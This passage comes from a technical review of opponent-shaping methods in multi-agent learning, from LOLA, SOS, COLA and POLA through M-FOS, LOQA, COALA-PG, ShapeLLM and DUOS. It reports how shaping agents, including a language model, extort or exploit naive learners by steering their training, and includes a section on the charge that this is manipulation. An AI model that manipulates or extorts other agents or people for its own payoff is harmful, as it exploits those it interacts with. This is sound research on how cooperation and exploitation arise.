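If both riders now use exact LOLA with a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the first rider predicts that the second will change *y* by 0.1 × (2 − 2*s*), which would bring the sum to 0.8*s* + 0.2. It therefore tries to maximise −(0.8*s* + 0.2)² + 2*x*. The derivative with respect to *x* is −1.6 × (0.8*s* + 0.2) + 2, which is zero when 0.8*s* + 0.2 = 1.25, or *s* = 1.3125. The second rider's calculation is the same. The total payoff at this value of *s* is about −0.82, so if the riders push equally hard, each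 gets about −0.41 instead of 0.

The shape term causes the damage. At *s* = 1, where naive learners stop, the naive and anticipate terms are both zero, but the shape term is +0.4. Each rider pushes harder because a naive opponent would respond by easing off. At *s* = 1.3125, each rider predicts at every step that the other will reduce its force by 0.0625, but neither changes its force. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

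The other versions of LOLA also fail here. The 2017 rule, which omits the anticipate term, stops at *s* = 1.25 with a total of about −0.63. The first-order rule with both terms stops at *s* = 4/3 with a total of about −0.89. Lowering the look-ahead rate reduces the harm but weakens the shaping that makes LOLA useful elsewhere.

### Shaping only when it is safe

LookAhead stops at *s* = 1 in the tandem game, as naive learners do, but it mostly defects in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues designed Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) to combine the benefits of LookAhead and LOLA. SOS leaves the naive and anticipate terms unchanged and multiplies the shape term by a number *p* between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step.

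Two rules set *p*. The first applies when the shape term points against LookAhead's update, and SOS then shrinks the term until the combined update points at least partly in LookAhead's direction. The second applies near a fixed point of the game, a point where all the naive gradients are zero. It caps *p* at the squared length of the naive gradients, so the shape term shrinks to zero as the agents approach that point.

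The tandem game illustrates the first of these rules. At *s* = 4/3, where first-order LOLA gets stuck, the LookAhead and shape terms cancel exactly. With the paper's setting, SOS halves the shape term there, so the LookAhead term outweighs it and the riders ease off towards *s* = 1. In 300 runs with a learning rate of 0.1, SOS agents reached an average payoff of 0, while LOLA agents averaged −4/9 each.

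Letcher and colleagues prove that, with small enough learning steps, SOS can converge only to a fixed point of the game. If it starts close enough to a stable fixed point, it converges to that point. It also almost surely avoids strict saddles, which are fixed points with at least one direction in which naive learners would move away.

These theorems don't guarantee a good outcome. They apply equally to all stable fixed points, whatever the payoffs, and they don't cover agents that start far from one. The convergence theorem also requires an invertible matrix of second derivatives. The tandem game doesn't have one, because its fixed points form a line and none attracts the agents more than its neighbours. So even in the game that motivated SOS, the evidence that it works is partly experimental. The same is true of the evidence for cooperation in the iterated dilemma, where SOS agents did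 about as well as LOLA agents over 300 runs and mostly played tit-for-tat.

SOS also relies on LookAhead being safe to follow. In chicken, agents that look too far ahead can keep going straight because each predicts that the other will swerve, and SOS's comparison with LookAhead can't correct that mistake. When Hutter used the first-order version of SOS in chicken with a large look-ahead rate, both agents ended up going straight. His exact version avoided this but did no better than naive learning.

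A further problem is that principals who choose their agents' learning rules separately can face a prisoner's dilemma, with SOS as cooperation and LOLA as defection. In the original SOS, all agents share one value of *p*, which assumes more coordination than competing principals would have, so Hutter let each agent calculate its own. He then ran LOLA and SOS agents against themselves and each other in the tandem game, 100 times for each pairing, with all rates at 0.1. Two SOS agents did better than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploited an SOS agent, and a principal did better by choosing LOLA whatever the other principal chose.

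If one rider uses exact LOLA and the other is naive, the sum of their forces, *s*, settles at about 1.12, but the individual forces keep changing. At each step, the LOLA rider pushes about 0.024 harder and the naive rider eases off by the same amount, so the LOLA rider's payoff keeps rising and the other's keeps falling. An SOS rider also eases off against LOLA, because its update can't oppose LookAhead's, and LookAhead eases off whenever *s* is above 1. The LOLA rider's advantage therefore grows with the length of training, so the ranking of payoffs in this game is more informative than their size. Hutter concludes that we should expect principals to choose LOLA unless they coordinate. The guarantees of SOS are of little use to a principal whose opponent hasn't also adopted it.

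### Agents with a true picture of each other

When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. Earlier work had suggested that this mistake may cause the trouble in the tandem game. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *COLA* by building agents that don't make the mistake.

One way to do this is to use higher orders of LOLA. Second-order LOLA assumes an ordinary LOLA opponent, third-order LOLA assumes a second-order one, and so on. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the resting point is 1 for naive learners, 1.3125 for ordinary LOLA, about 1.12 for second-order LOLA and about 1.19 for third-order LOLA, and it approaches about 1.17 as the order increases. If the sequence converges smoothly enough, its limit is consistent, which means that each agent's update is the correct response to the update the other actually makes.

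But the sequence doesn't always converge. Willi and colleagues measured how far each order was from consistency in the tandem game. At a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the error fell from 0.08 for ordinary LOLA to 0.000002 at the sixth order. At a rate of 1, it grew from 128 to 131,072. Each order also needs higher derivatives than the one before.

Consistent LOLA, or COLA, goes straight for the limit. Let *f* be the agent's update and *g* the opponent's, each a function of both agents' parameters. With a rate α for both the learning step and the look-ahead, consistency requires:

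*f* = α × ∂/∂*x* of *V*(*x*, *y* + *g*)  and  *g* = α × ∂/∂*y* of *W*(*x* + *f*, *y*)

COLA represents *f* and *g* as two neural networks. It samples many pairs of parameters, measures the gap between the two sides of each equation, and trains the networks to minimize it. The trained networks then provide the agents' updates. The method requires only second derivatives, and in the tandem game it reduced the error to almost zero even at a rate of 1.

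LOLA's false assumption about its opponent makes the harm from arrogance larger but does not cause it. Willi and colleagues prove that consistent updates, in which each agent correctly predicts the other's update, can still fail to preserve any of the tandem game's fixed points. By their formula for that game, at a rate of 0.1, the solution that the higher orders approach stops at *s* ≈ 1.17, with a total payoff of −0.40. That is about half the loss from exact LOLA, but still worse than naive learning. Two agents can predict each other perfectly and both push too hard, because each still gains from pushing harder given how the other responds.

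COLA's clearest advantage is stability at high look-ahead rates. In the game where the players get −*xy* and *xy*, Willi and colleagues prove that LOLA and SOS diverge at any rate above 1, while the consistent linear update converges at every rate, and faster at higher ones. The proof covers only this game. In other games, consistent updates may not exist or may not be unique. The tandem game has at least two, although COLA found similar ones across training runs.

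The other results are experimental. In a version of the ultimatum game, one player offers an even or an uneven split of ten dollars, and the other can reject an uneven one, leaving both with nothing. At a high look-ahead rate, only COLA reliably reached the even split. In the iterated dilemma at a look-ahead rate of 1, COLA agents learned a noisy strategy similar to tit-for-tat and got close to the best total payoff. At a rate of 0.03, agents trained with any of the methods defected. COLA was also much further from true consistency in the iterated dilemma than in the simpler games, so its success there is weaker evidence that consistency itself helps. All these games have only a handful of parameters, and Willi and colleagues leave larger networks to future work.

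Competitive Gradient Descent is another rule for learning in games. Its inventors had stated that it reproduces higher-order LOLA, but Willi and colleagues show in the same paper that it reproduces higher-order LookAhead instead. It has no shape term, and it defects in the iterated dilemma even at a high look-ahead rate.

### When the same behaviour leads to different updates

LOLA takes its steps in parameter space, but the game's payoffs depend only on the agents' behaviour. The same behaviour can be parameterised in many ways, and LOLA's result may depend on which parameterisation the programmer picked.

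The tandem game gives an extreme case. Suppose the programmer stores each force as twice a new parameter, so that *x* = 2*u* and *y* = 2*v*. The game is the same, but a gradient step in *v* is now twice as long and each unit of *v* moves the force by two, so the predicted change in *y* is four times as large. A look-ahead rate of 0.1 therefore acts like a rate of 0.4. Exact LOLA's resting point moves from *s* = 1.3125 to *s* = 21, where the total payoff is −840, while naive learners still stop at *s* = 1.

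Zhao and colleagues show that this happens with neural networks too. They took two networks with the same architecture but different weights, chosen to give both exactly the same policy in the iterated dilemma. After one LOLA update with identical settings, the two policies were very different.

Their remedy, proximal LOLA (POLA), has the agent search for the new policy that maximises its payoff after the opponent's response, minus a penalty for changing its behaviour. The penalty compares action probabilities before and after the update, so it does not depend on how the policy is parameterised. The agent assumes that the opponent chooses its response in the same way. Zhao and colleagues prove that if each search has a single best answer, agents that behave alike before the update also behave alike after it.

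Strictly speaking, neural networks violate the condition that there is a single best answer, because many settings of the weights produce the same policy. This can cause harm only if the tied settings behave differently. Finding the best answer exactly is also usually infeasible, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it by taking many small gradient steps, which makes the updates nearly independent of the parameters.

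They compared the methods in an iterated dilemma equivalent to the one from 2017, with 20 runs for each and the best settings they found. Each agent's policy was a list of five values, a neural network, or the same list after a change of coordinates that mixes the values. The new coordinates can still express every policy that the original list can. The table gives the average probability of cooperating at the end of training.

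| Method | Form of the policy | Opening move | After mutual cooperation | After cooperating with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | List | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| LOLA | Mixed list | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| POLA | List | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| POLA | Neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| POLA | Mixed list | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

LOLA learns tit-for-tat perfectly with a plain list, but with the coordinates mixed it almost always defects, except just after an opponent has exploited it. POLA sustains mutual cooperation in all three forms, but its networks still cooperate 45 per cent of the time with an opponent that has just defected on them, which makes them much more forgiving than tit-for-tat.

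The gap between POLA and LOLA was wider in harder settings. Zhao and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents with each method, using recurrent networks with a memory of the whole game. POLA agents nearly always cooperated with each other and mostly defected against a program that always defects. LOLA agents often ended up defecting against each other. In the Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the best cooperative score.

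POLA has another advantage when an agent has to estimate its opponent's policy from play. The agent must choose a form for its model of the opponent, and with LOLA that choice can decide the result. When Zhao and colleagues used the mixed coordinates only for the opponent model, LOLA agents cooperated on the first move 8 per cent of the time, and POLA agents did so 85 per cent of the time. In the Coin Game, POLA agents cooperated only a little less when they had to estimate the opponent, a much smaller drop than the one reported for LOLA in 2017.

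POLA requires a lot of computation. With the settings for the long-memory dilemma, a single update takes 600 batches of 2,000 simulated games, and one training run of the Coin Game took about a day on a graphics processor. The theorem covers only independence from parameterization and doesn't guarantee that POLA agents converge or cooperate. As in LOLA, each agent wrongly assumes that its opponent learns in a simpler way than it actually does. SOS and COLA still depend on how the programmer parameterizes the policy.

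All of these fixes still require inside knowledge. Even when a POLA agent estimates its opponent's policy, it uses the opponent's rewards and a simulator of the game to predict what the opponent will learn. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) proposes a later method in the same line, which still assumes full access to the opponent's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients.

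## Shaping a learner from its behaviour alone

LOLA and its successors need the opponent's parameters, or at least its payoffs and a model of how it learns. But learning also changes how the opponent plays in the next episode, which any agent playing against it can observe. With enough episodes, an agent can learn by trial and error how its own behaviour affects what others learn. Comparing such agents with LOLA shows what access to parameters adds. Experiments with these agents have also produced the most detailed explanation so far of why shaping leads to cooperation.

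### The opponent's learning as a game

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats shaping as a separate game, called a meta-game, in which each step is a whole episode of the ordinary game. The shaping agent, M-FOS, picks a policy for the episode, the two agents play, and the opponent then updates its parameters with whatever learning rule it has. In the small games this repeats 100 times, and training adjusts how M-FOS picks its policies to increase its total payoff over all 100 episodes. M-FOS can therefore accept a loss now for a gain fifty updates later, whereas LOLA accounts for only a step or so of its opponent's learning.

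Training M-FOS doesn't require differentiating through the opponent's learning. Lu and colleagues used two general-purpose methods: PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a genetic algorithm, which tries many randomly altered versions and keeps the best. Although M-FOS is called "model-free", it takes both players' current policies as input in the small games, which in the iterated prisoner's dilemma means five probabilities each. It works from the record of play only in the Coin Game.

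In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from the 2017 LOLA experiments, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. LOLA averaged −1.30 against the same kind of opponent, and mutual cooperation gives each player −1. The naive learner could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting. It did worse because M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then keeps switching between a demanding policy and outright defection, and the learner updates in steps too small to keep up.

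To test whether the lag fully explained the result, Lu and colleagues built an opponent that receives M-FOS's next policy in advance and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. Its policy was close to extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the other agent's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains.

Foerster and colleagues had suspected that a wider search might exploit LOLA, and M-FOS did so when trained with the genetic algorithm, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. With PPO, the same pairing ended at −1.03 and −1.02, close to mutual cooperation. The paper's main table reports the better of the two methods. In chicken, with a penalty of 100 for a crash, two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because each went straight to try to make the other swerve.

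Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and mostly played tit-for-tat. They reached this result with a training schedule in which each agent first played only naive learners, then played other M-FOS agents increasingly often. According to Lu and colleagues, without this schedule the outcome depends heavily on the starting parameters.

### Shaping through estimated payoffs

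M-FOS has to train on many complete learning runs, each from a new opponent's first update to its last. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by assuming that the opponent picks each action with a probability proportional to e to the power *Q*, where *Q* is the action's value, the total payoff the opponent can expect after taking it.

The agent can change the values of the opponent's actions by changing how it responds to them. Suppose cooperating and defecting are both worth 2 to the opponent, so that it cooperates half the time. If the agent punishes defection and the value of defecting falls to 1, the opponent's probability of cooperating rises to 73 per cent. LOQA estimates the opponent's values from sampled games and differentiates them with respect to the agent's own parameters. Its update contains the usual term, which makes the agent's profitable actions more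 likely, and a shaping term, which makes the opponent's actions more likely when they benefit the agent. Neither term uses the opponent's parameters, but the agent needs to know the opponent's payoffs.

In the iterated dilemma, LOQA learned a policy similar to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, LOQA agents averaged a reward of about 0.3 per step with each other, against 0.35 for agents that always cooperate, and lost 0.05 per step to an opponent that always defects. POLA protected agents similarly well against defectors but took eight hours to train instead of two. LOQA's advantage grew on larger grids, where an agent needs several moves to retaliate. All three LOQA runs met the strictest standard on grids up to six by six, while no POLA or M-FOS run met it on grids larger than three by three. Aghajohari and colleagues mostly trained a single agent against itself and its past versions, which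 can favour cooperation for reasons unrelated to shaping. Agents trained without self-play cooperated somewhat less with each other.

Advantage Alignment, by Duque and colleagues, reduces the same idea to a single formula, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets out. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average choice in that situation. The method trains the agent on its own advantage plus an extra term:

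β × γ × (the agent's past advantages, added up) × (the opponent's advantage from the agent's present action and its own)

β sets the strength of shaping, and γ is the discount factor, which also makes older advantages count for less. Suppose βγ is 0.5 and the present actions have an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for the opponent. If the agent's past advantages add up to +2, the total is −1 + (0.5 × 2 × 3) = 2, and training encourages the generous action. If they add up to −2, the total is −4, and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to reciprocate both good and bad treatment. The formula needs no second derivatives and extends to more than two agents.

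Independent attempts to reproduce these two methods' results have mostly failed. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced LOQA's result in the iterated dilemma in one of three runs with the published settings and in none of three with the settings in the released code. Advantage Alignment has no public code for that experiment, so they rebuilt the method, and none of their six runs reproduced the result. They didn't test either method's results in the Coin Game.

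*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) proposes differentiating through the opponent's beliefs instead of its parameters. The method improved behaviour in controlled games with mixed motives. In richer games with hidden roles, the results depended heavily on how well the agent estimated values and how strongly it weighted the shaping gradient.

### Giving an action credit for what the opponent learns from it

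To learn shaping by trial and error, an agent must correctly credit each of its actions for its effect on the opponent's learning. This is difficult because learners usually update on a minibatch, a set of games played in parallel. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) derived COALA-PG, a rule that accounts for the minibatch, in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*.

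Suppose a naive learner plays 100 games in parallel with a shaper, then updates once on all of them. In one game, the shaper defects and gains 2 points. This defection changes the learner only a hundredth as much as defecting in all 100 games would. If defecting in all 100 would make the shaper lose 5 points per game after the update, the single defection makes it lose 0.05 points per game. The update affects all 100 later games, so the shaper loses 5 points in total, more than the 2 it gained. A shaper that looked only at the game in which it defected would compare a gain of 2 with a loss of 0.05, and would learn to defect.

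COALA-PG corrects the comparison. With *B* parallel games, the rule multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by this credit:

(1/*B*) × (reward in the rest of this episode, in this game) + (1/*B*) × (reward in all later episodes, in all *B* games)

It then sums the results over all the games instead of averaging them. Each action has only about 1/*B* of the influence on the learner's update, so an average would shrink the shaping signal towards zero as the minibatch grew. According to Meulemans and colleagues, M-FOS gives the current episode too much weight, and so loses much of the signal when it has to learn from sampled games.

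The shaper is a recurrent network whose memory persists across many episodes, so it can respond to signs that its opponent has changed. It isn't given the opponent's parameters or told whether the opponent is a naive learner or another shaper. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with COALA-PG extorted naive learners and, after training in a mixed group, cooperated with each other. Agents with the same network but trained with the M-FOS rule ended up defecting.

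### Shaping language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied the meta-game to language models. In their method, ShapeLLM, both players start from gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and PPO adjusts a small set of added weights in each. A trial has five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The naive model updates after every episode, and the shaper updates only after the whole trial. Both models' prompts contain the rules and the last round's moves. The shaper's prompt also contains a running count of outcomes across episodes, which shows how the opponent's play has shifted.

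The table gives average payoffs per round after training, over five runs for most entries and ten for some baselines. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4, and the other payoffs are the usual 3, 1 and 0. In the stag hunt, the players get 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0.

| Game | Each of two naive models | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
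|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays the shaper 6 | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The running count alone doesn't produce these results. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive models a count for the current episode, both still defected in the dilemma. In chicken, the model with the count seemed to gain an advantage, but lost it when relabelling the opponent's actions changed how the opponent played at the start.

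The naive model's 0.10 in the first row is too low for extortion, because it could have got at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held steady for a while and then slowly cut back further, until it defected almost every time against an opponent that still cooperated. The opponent probably kept cooperating because a model that has almost stopped defecting rarely samples the action that would bring it a higher reward, so its training has little to correct it with. The experiment used one small model that answered with a single token, and no shaper played against another shaper. It shows that a language model can steer another's training through play alone, but not that shaping makes language models cooperate in an ordinary dilemma.

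### What access to parameters adds

DUOS, by Lee and colleagues, is the most recent method and uses the least information. It is a learning rule that another learning process discovered. After each match of 20 rounds, a network takes the agent's own record of play and payoffs and outputs a change to the agent's policy. While in use, the network never receives the opponent's policy, parameters, payoffs or learning rule.

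Over 50 matches of the iterated dilemma, DUOS raised a naive learner's cooperation rate from about half to 92.9 per cent, while DUOS itself cooperated only 16.4 per cent of the time by the end. In a rerun where DUOS played its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated only 14.1 per cent of the time, so the shaping depended on DUOS changing its policy over the matches. DUOS reached 99.8 per cent mutual cooperation with a copy of itself, but this result is less informative than it looks because self-play training credited both copies with their average payoff, which rewards cooperation directly.

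Lee and colleagues also ran a tournament in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. DUOS averaged 2.18 per round, a version of LOLA that estimates its opponent's policy averaged 1.96, and M-FOS, which received the opponent's policy, averaged 1.91. The entrants differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of access to the opponent's policy, but more information didn't guarantee a better score. In the Coin Game, DUOS didn't shape its opponent, because the rule it discovered was ordinary reinforcement learning.

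Shaping doesn't depend on access to the opponent's parameters, but access makes it faster and more exact, and mainly reduces the experience an agent needs. LOLA can calculate the effect of its behaviour on the opponent's next step from the first update onwards. Without this access, an agent has to learn that effect from a large number of learning careers. In the iterated dilemma, this took 256,000 careers for a version of DUOS trained only in self-play and about 2.8 million for M-FOS trained to play against itself. Meulemans and colleagues show that LOLA's gradient is a special case of their own gradient, which can be estimated from play without second derivatives.

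### How extortion turns into cooperation

A shaper maximises its own payoff, so it exploits a naive learner. Yet two shapers can end up cooperating, and Meulemans and colleagues trace this to extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in the iterated prisoner's dilemma in 2012.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one extortion strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after the opponent has exploited it, 7/26 after it has exploited the opponent, and never after mutual defection. In the long run, the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does. The opponent gets 1 if it always defects and 1.91 if it always cooperates, in which case the extortioner gets 3.73. Although this split is unfair, always cooperating is the opponent's best reply, and a naive learner that follows its own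 gradient will move towards it.

If two of these extortioners meet, each one's gain must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. They defect on each other and get 1 each. But an agent that cooperates more with an extortioner raises its own payoff, whereas cooperating with an unconditional defector only lowers it. So if both extortioners keep learning, both gradients point towards cooperation.

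Meulemans and colleagues observed each stage in agents with five-probability policies and exact gradients. Shapers that initially always defected learned to extort naive learners. When two of these shapers then trained against each other, they moved from extortion to cooperation. This progression also explains why M-FOS training begins with naive learners and ends with other shapers.

Shapers that stop training after the first stage score poorly against each other. In the tournament run by Lee and colleagues, M-FOS and SHAPER, another method that works from its own history, had trained only against naive learners. They averaged 1.42 and 1.35 against each other, not far above the score for mutual defection. In chicken, where each player gets 0 for a crash and 3 if both swerve, they got 0.06 and 0.26.

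Shapers that train without any naive learners don't even learn to extort. In 32 runs, Meulemans and colleagues found that groups made up only of shapers stayed in mutual defection, while mixed groups of shapers and naive learners came to cooperate. A shaper updates only after a long series of episodes, so in a group of shapers no agent sees another learn during play, and nothing in its experience shows that reciprocity could make others more cooperative. In a mixed group, shapers have an incentive to move from defection to extortion because of the naive learners, and from extortion to cooperation because of the other shapers. The self-play version of DUOS reached cooperation without naive learners, but its two copies shared their payoffs.

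### Why looking further ahead can make LOLA fail

LOLA agents learn to cooperate with each other, although neither trains against a naive learner, because each agent simulates one. It takes the other agent's current parameters and calculates how one or more naive learning steps would change them.

If the agent simulates only a few steps of its opponent's learning, the simulated opponent stays close to the real one. The gradient then includes an incentive to shape the opponent, which comes from the simulated learning, and an incentive to cooperate, because the opponent's actual policy is itself partly extortionate and rewards cooperation. Over many steps, the simulated opponent moves far from the real one and gives in, so the agent optimises against an opponent more compliant than the one it faces.

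Meulemans and colleagues tested this with a version of LOLA that can simulate any number of steps. Agents with few look-ahead steps cooperated, while agents with many got low payoffs. To find out why, the researchers froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The policy extorted the learner into unfair cooperation. The low payoffs between the LOLA agents therefore came from both trying to extort each other, not from unconditional defection. Adding the ordinary gradient against the opponent's current policy, which restores the missing incentive, improved the results.

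The number of look-ahead steps affects how to interpret the results of such an experiment. Agents that fail to cooperate at 20 steps may still be able to shape each other, and cooperation at one step may depend on how poorly the agents foresee each other's learning.

### Cooperation in a mixed pool

All these experiments divide the agents into fast naive learners and slow shapers, or make one agent simulate the other's learning. In February 2026, Weis and colleagues asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning could produce the same effect if each agent played both roles. A network with a memory can adapt to its partner within an episode without changing its weights (in-context learning). It therefore learns quickly within an episode and slowly between episodes, when training updates its weights.

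Weis and colleagues used the mixed pool described earlier, in which agents played half their games against other learners and half against fixed policies, without being told which they faced. Each fixed policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, drawn at random between 0 and 1. They trained agents with either A2C, a standard method that learns directly from rewards, or their own Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which learns to predict how games unfold and favours actions that do well in simulated continuations. Over ten runs, both kinds of agent came to cooperate with other learners.

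The researchers then built up the proposed mechanism in stages. An agent trained only against fixed policies learned to identify each one and switch to the best reply within the episode. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it, since an agent that adapts to its partner can also be led by it. Finally, they trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each one's extortion made the other more cooperative within the episode, and the weight updates reinforced the change. Pairs trained with PPI settled into cooperation, while pairs trained with A2C moved towards it at first but later fell back into mutual defection in some of the five runs.

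Two changes to the mixed pool eliminated cooperation. In one, the agents played only other learners. For PPI, this change also replaced the games used for pretraining, so the absence of fixed partners may not explain the whole effect. In the other, the agents received either the fixed partner's five probabilities or a signal that the partner was a learner. Both kinds of agent then ended in mutual defection.

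The harm from extra information fits the account of extortion. An agent that knows a fixed partner's probabilities can learn the best reply to them directly, so it doesn't need to adapt during the episode. If it doesn't adapt, other agents can't lead it towards cooperation. The signal also lets it keep a separate policy for learners, which puts it in much the same position as an agent that meets only learners. Weis and colleagues added the probabilities and the signal together, so we can't tell from their experiment which one caused the harm. Still, giving agents access to each other's parameters will probably change what they need to learn, as well as what they know.

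The evidence that mixed pools produce cooperation comes largely from one research group, since several of the researchers behind COALA-PG also worked on the 2026 experiment. COALA-PG has no public code, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt it. They reproduced the extortion of naive learners but not the cooperation in a mixed pool.

### The charge of manipulation

If cooperation between shapers begins with extortion, shaping may be just a form of manipulation. M-FOS's developers raise this concern in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. They report that M-FOS exploits weaker learners unless its objective prevents it, and suggest that future agents might extort by default. They also cite Manfred Milinski's argument that extortion is in a sense prosocial because it induces cooperation, though on unequal terms. Some people accept a lower payoff to punish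 an extortioner, but the artificial opponents that M-FOS exploited never did this.

However, some naive learners do better with a shaper than without one. The 2017 experiments showed this for naive learners that faced LOLA in the iterated dilemma. With ShapeLLM, the naive model's payoff in the stag hunt tripled. Meulemans and colleagues tested COALA-PG in CleanUp-lite, a game in which two players harvest apples that grow only if someone cleans a polluted river. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do more than their share of the cleaning, but also to attack less. The naive learners earned more than they did with other shaping methods, but the comparison does not show whether they would have been better off without a shaper.

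Whether shaping benefits the opponent depends on the game and on how far ahead the shaper plans. The shaper's best outcome is also the opponent's in the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. There, M-FOS, which plans over 100 updates, left a naive learner slightly worse off than another naive learner would have, while LOLA, which looks one step ahead, left it better off. An extorted agent that gets more than the mutual-defection payoff is accepting a poor offer that is still its best reply. An agent that gets less, like ShapeLLM's opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, is losing because its learning has failed to keep up, and "manipulation" fits that case much better.

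Changing the shaper's objective can remove the unfairness. When M-FOS maximised the average payoff of both players instead of its own, it led every opponent tested to full mutual cooperation. But a principal who profits from extortion has no reason to choose that objective. The Cooperative AI Foundation article therefore considers defences against extortion, such as training against shapers, refusing to play with extortioners, or reporting them to an enforcement agency. It warns that if the main defence is a more sophisticated learning algorithm, the people protected from extortion will be those who can afford the most computing power.

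## Training agents whose actions depend on each other's parameters

Hutter's agents differentiate through the opponent's learning step during training, and they act on a prediction of what the opponent will do. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Hutter's was still the only published work on machine learning in program equilibrium as of 2023.

### Two agents that predict each other

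The table lists the four probabilities that make up a policy in Hutter's model, with the symbol for each and its value for ε-grounded FairBot.

| Symbol | Probability of | Value for ε-grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | using the prediction | 1 − ε |
| *u* | cooperating when ignoring the prediction | 1 |
| *c* | cooperating after predicted cooperation | 1 |
| *d* | cooperating after predicted defection | 0 |

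Each prediction is a chain of simulations that ends when a simulated agent ignores its own prediction. Hutter sums all possible chains, which form a geometric series, to get a closed formula.

With two actions the formula is easy to derive. If agent A cooperates with probability *p* and agent B with probability *q*, then A's policy gives:

*p* = (1 − *s*) × *u* + *s* × (*c* × *q* + *d* × (1 − *q*))

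Let *m* = (1 − *s*) × *u* + *s* × *d*, which is how often A cooperates with an opponent that always defects. Let *k* = *s* × (*c* − *d*), which is A's coupling to B, or how much *p* rises for each unit by which *q* rises. Then *p* = *m* + *kq*. With capital letters for B's numbers, *q* = *M* + *Kp*. Solving the two equations gives:

*p* = (*m* + *kM*) / (1 − *kK*)  and  *q* = (*M* + *Km*) / (1 − *kK*)

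Suppose that both agents use their prediction 90 per cent of the time and copy it. When they ignore it, A always cooperates and B cooperates half the time. Both couplings are then 0.9, *m* is 0.1 and *M* is 0.05, so:

*p* = (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.763

*q* = (0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.737

B defects on its own initiative in only 5 per cent of its decisions, but because each agent copies the other, both end up defecting about a quarter of the time. With Hutter's payoffs (30 each for mutual cooperation, 10 each for mutual defection, 40 and 0 if only one defects), A gets 24.5 and B gets 25.5. B would have got 30 if it had always cooperated when ignoring its prediction. If neither agent could use predictions, B could have raised its payoff from 30 to 35 by cooperating only half the time.

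The formula gives probabilities, and each agent draws its action from them separately. Hutter points out that the two actions are therefore uncorrelated. In the example, both agents cooperate in 56 per cent of rounds, which is the product of their individual probabilities of cooperating (0.763 × 0.737). Changing B's policy changes how likely A is to cooperate, but B's action in a particular round gives no information about A's.

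### Why naive learners still defect

A's expected payoff in this dilemma is 10 − 10*p* + 30*q*. Replacing *q* with *M* + *Kp* gives:

A's payoff = 10 + 30*M* + (30*K* − 10) × *p*

A naive learner treats *M* and *K* as fixed, so it can improve its payoff only by changing *p*. Cooperating more raises A's payoff if B's coupling is above one third and lowers it if B's coupling is below. Hutter starts each run with random parameters close to zero, which the sigmoid function converts into probabilities close to 0.5. An agent that cooperates half the time after either prediction has a coupling of about zero, which is below the threshold, so both naive learners reduce their cooperation until they always defect. Neither gains anything by becoming more responsive, because A's own coupling affects its payoff only through *p*.

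Under LOLA, each agent has an incentive to become responsive. B's payoff contains the corresponding factor, 30*k* − 10, so A can turn B's next learning step towards cooperation by raising *k*. A raises *k* by cooperating more when it predicts cooperation and less when it predicts defection. LOLA's shape term accounts for this benefit.

Naive learners can become less cooperative even when they start in a cooperative state. Hutter started pairs of agents with policies close to ε-grounded FairBot, with *s*, *u* and *c* at about 95 per cent and *d* at about 5 per cent. Cooperation between naive learners began to decline after a few hundred steps, while LOLA agents kept cooperating for all 1,000 steps.

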